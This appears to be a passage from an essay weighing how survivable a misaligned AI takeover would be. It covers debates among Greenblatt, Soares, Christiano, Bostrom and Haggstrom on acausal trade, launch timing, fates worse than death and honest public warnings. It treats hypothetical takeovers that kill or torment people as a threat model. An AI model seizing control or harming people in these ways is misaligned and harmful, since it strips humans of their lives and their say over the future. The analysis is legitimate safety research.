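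In 2023, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt also described one plausible outcome in which acausal trade eventually makes the universe look much the same whether people or AIs had won. If so, a takeover would do most of its harm to people now alive, and the survival odds would be among the most important facts about it, nearly the reverse of the usual argument. This outcome requires trade on a far larger scale than the small trades that might save people's lives.

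### People who would settle for a small world

Some people care about more than their own lives but don't think a future with a trillion times as many people is a trillion times better. One commenter on Soares's 2022 essay about decision theory would gladly take a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including the commenter's loved ones, over a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of anything at all. The commenter considers two rooms with a trillion people each virtually as good as one room with two trillion.

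Soares guessed the reverse, that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. Another participant objected that the commenter had confused enjoying other people's company with wanting them to have good lives. You would not want the only other person in the universe to suffer, even if they lived on a planet you could never reach. The commenter replied that someone can care about everyone impartially and still think each extra person adds less than the last.

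That reply is coherent, and it makes survival odds matter a great deal. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, more than enough for 100 million people. But the commenter wanted a utopia, and survivors in cramped shelters wouldn't have one. If half of the takeovers that people survive leave them flourishing, the expected loss for someone with these values is

0.20 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 12.5%

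in the hopeful case and 19% in the grim one. If survivors always flourish, the losses are 5% and 18%. For people who would settle for a small world, then, an estimate of survival is of limited use unless it also covers how survivors would live.

### Delay or speed

Ordinary causes kill about 170,000 people a day, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Someone who cares only about people now alive therefore loses something by waiting for safer AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest case, people with 40 years left to live could gain 1,400 years, and would accept any chance of annihilation below 97%.

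In that bet, a failed launch kills everyone. Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, "plausibly as high as 100%", because it is far from certain that it would kill everyone. He cites Christiano and Greenblatt for this. But much of Greenblatt's hope depends on trade with aliens and distant civilisations, and Bostrom sets such ideas aside as too exotic for his paper.

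The 100% also depends on how long the survivors of a takeover live. If x is the chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity, and each survivor lives L more years on average, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 0.5 × L > 40

If L is 1,400, this is true even when a takeover is certain, because half the population gets 1,400 years and the average is 700. If the AI leaves survivors with their ordinary 40 years, the highest acceptable x is 98.6%, only slightly above the 97.1% for a takeover that kills everyone. Survival therefore makes much difference to this bet only if the AI also gives survivors the medicine. An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might do that, since the treatment would take few resources, but it might also leave them alone.

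Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the danger. His formula for the best launch date can be rearranged into a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk of dying in the launch has fallen to

(h − m) / (h + r)

Here h is the yearly death rate before the launch, m is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 20% a year, r is about 0.22. With h at 1 in 40, people should launch once the risk is down to 9.8%.

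The hopeful case starts at 10%, so its best wait is about five weeks. The grim case starts at almost 19%, and its best wait is nearly three years. Someone who cares only about living people should therefore wait less if takeovers are often survivable. This assumes that survivors get 1,400 years of life. If they get 40, the best wait is nearly the same in both cases.

The model's death rate of 2.5% a year is also too high. It follows from an average of 40 remaining years only if people are equally likely to die at any age. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of humanity a year, because most people alive are not yet old. The difference matters because the model's recommended waits are short, and far fewer people would die during them than the 2.5% rate implies. With a rate of 0.75%, the rule is to wait until the risk falls to 2.9%.

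| Assumptions | Best wait, hopeful case | Best wait, grim case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% die each year; takeover survivors get 1,400 years | 5 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 2.5% die each year; takeover survivors get 40 years | 3.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.75% die each year; takeover survivors get 1,400 years | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.75% die each year; takeover survivors get 40 years | 8.5 years | 8.6 years |

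The waits in the last two rows are slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. The table also leaves out discounting and the quality of life, which Bostrom adds in later versions. He ends up favouring fast progress until powerful AI exists and then, in many cases, a pause of months or a few years while researchers test the real system. He warns that governments could handle a pause badly, for example by driving the work into secret military projects, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

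A footnote allows the risk to stand for the average share of people who die, and one commenter found that this has a troubling consequence. Killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, which scores higher in the simplest model than the present 40. It also scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the certain deaths to that gamble, because the survivors could rebuild, but most people would find even the certain deaths monstrous.

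Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes. These are good reasons not to read the 97% as advice, but they don't answer the commenter's main point that the average lifespan can be the same whether a disaster leaves survivors or kills everyone.

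The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation is based on people's welfare rather than on what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers love for other living people but thinks it roughly cancels out, since old and young people care about each other. Haggstrom answers that he also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he dreads politicians using Bostrom's paper as a guide.

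Bostrom has defended the narrow focus as one part of a larger moral view, and notes that governments mostly spend money on their living citizens. That is true of budgets, but a government that spends little on the year 2500 may still be unwilling to risk there being no one alive then. The objection about consent also gets stronger if takeovers are survivable. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch. Young and healthy people would bear most of the loss if it went wrong.

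### Survival that is worse than death

The calculations so far treat survival as at least as good as death, but some survivors might be worse off than the dead. Let a be the chance of a mildly good survival after a takeover and b the chance of a terrible one. If a mild survival is worth g compared with death, and a terrible one is as bad as −t, then takeover is worse on average than certain death when

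b × t > a × g

Suppose that in the hopeful case 74% of takeovers leave people mildly well off, 1% leave them in torment and 25% kill everyone. The 1% outweighs the 74% if a life of torment is more than 74 times as bad as a mildly good life is good. Much of that difference could come from torment lasting longer. An AI able to prevent ageing could keep its victims alive for 1,400 years, 35 times as long as the 40 years that people might otherwise have. Each year of torment would then need to be only a little more than twice as bad as a mildly good year is good.

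Better odds of survival could make a takeover more frightening to someone who accepts these numbers. If further evidence moved ten points from death to survival, with nine going to mild lives and one to torment, the good part would rise from 74 to 83, but the bad part would double.

The 1% is made up, and a guess like it can dominate the result even with no evidence behind it. Greenblatt mentions threats against somebody who cares about the victims as one way such outcomes could happen, but doesn't estimate the probability of those threats separately. Christiano doesn't think misaligned AI causes most of the risk of extreme suffering, and he isn't sure that a takeover makes such suffering more likely.

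If Christiano is right, preventing a takeover wouldn't necessarily prevent the worst outcomes. One critic of Bostrom's paper fears a future in which a few powerful people align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever. Another participant replied that machines that do everything better than people would remove the economic reason for servitude, but the critic answered that rulers may want to dominate others for its own sake. If torment follows 1% of takeovers and 1% of futures in which people keep control, lowering the chance of takeover doesn't change the overall chance of torment. Anyone whose main fear is a fate worse than death should therefore compare the risk of it in both futures.

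### What to tell the public

In 2023, while Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, a critic challenged Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. The critic said most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If survival is likely, the critic argued, telling people they will almost certainly die would scare them into supporting a cause whose leaders mainly want something else. The critic compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone on Earth.

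Soares denied misleading anyone, since he thinks it unlikely that people would survive, even confined to the solar system. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. He sees no need to mention possible rescue by aliens or simulators, just as people see no need to mention an afterlife when they warn a friend of a lethal danger.

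The seat-belt comparison works for the more remote kinds of rescue, since people who tell a friend to wear a seat belt don't add that the friend might go to heaven. But if half the passengers in crashes survived without seat belts, a road-safety campaign would be wrong to call every such crash fatal, and Greenblatt and Christiano expect many people to survive a takeover in the ordinary sense. So the dispute is mostly about the odds. Soares is sincere if he believes his own odds, but he should still tell listeners that other worried researchers disagree. Leaving this out seems to have misled some people. One reader of the thread had thought nearly everyone in the field expected extinction in more than 90% of outcomes from unaligned AI, and was surprised to find that they didn't.

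Another participant had the opposite worry, that a 50% chance of death sounded too mild. People who read about an AI's slight kindness might picture the other 50% as small utopias and prefer that gamble to halting AI and dying of old age. Bostrom's later calculation shows that the worry was reasonable. The participant wondered whether "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" might be an adequate simplification for beginners.

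Christiano answered that he objected to the simple message because it is wrong, not because it is too alarming. He guessed that losing control with a 50% chance of death is about 70% as alarming as with a 90% chance, and thought the difference mattered less than whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Someone else suggested that 50% might motivate people more, since a 90% chance can make effort seem pointless. None of them had evidence of how the public reacts.

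Even if falsely warning that a takeover would certainly kill everyone worked better at first, opponents could easily refute that claim without showing that takeover is unlikely or harmless. An honest warning can still be frightening. People can truthfully warn that a takeover might kill billions of people or everyone, that survivors would have no say in what came next, and that researchers disagree about how many people would survive.

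### Counting on rescue

One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that arguments about helpful aliens amount to giving up, because they leave people hoping for a desperate long shot that they can do almost nothing now to influence. Greenblatt takes the possibility of rescue by aliens much more seriously, but still called it "totally insane" to depend on it.

A rescue that happens regardless of what people do lowers the stakes of a takeover without making it harder to prevent. In the example, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point reduces extinction risk by 0.9 points if rescue is rare, but by only 0.25 points if it is common. Someone concerned only with extinction might therefore reasonably spend less on prevention, or accept more danger in return for faster medical progress, but this is no reason for someone concerned with the long-term future to do either.

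Acting on a mistaken belief in rescue is dangerous. Suppose leaders believe the hopeful case and speed up AI development, which raises the chance of takeover from 20% to 25%. They think this adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of extinction, but if the grim case is true, it adds 4.5. After a takeover, they can't go back and choose more caution.

Neglecting prevention could also make rescue less likely. Greenblatt pointed out that our work on alignment is logically tied to the total resources available for trade, because civilisations that reason as we do will tend to make the same choice. Suppose 80% of them keep control of their AIs, which leaves four possible rescuers for every civilisation in need. If they all relax because they expect to be rescued, and only 60% keep control, there are only 1.5 possible rescuers for each one in need. Twice as many civilisations would then need help,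 and the rescuers would have less than half as much to offer each of them.
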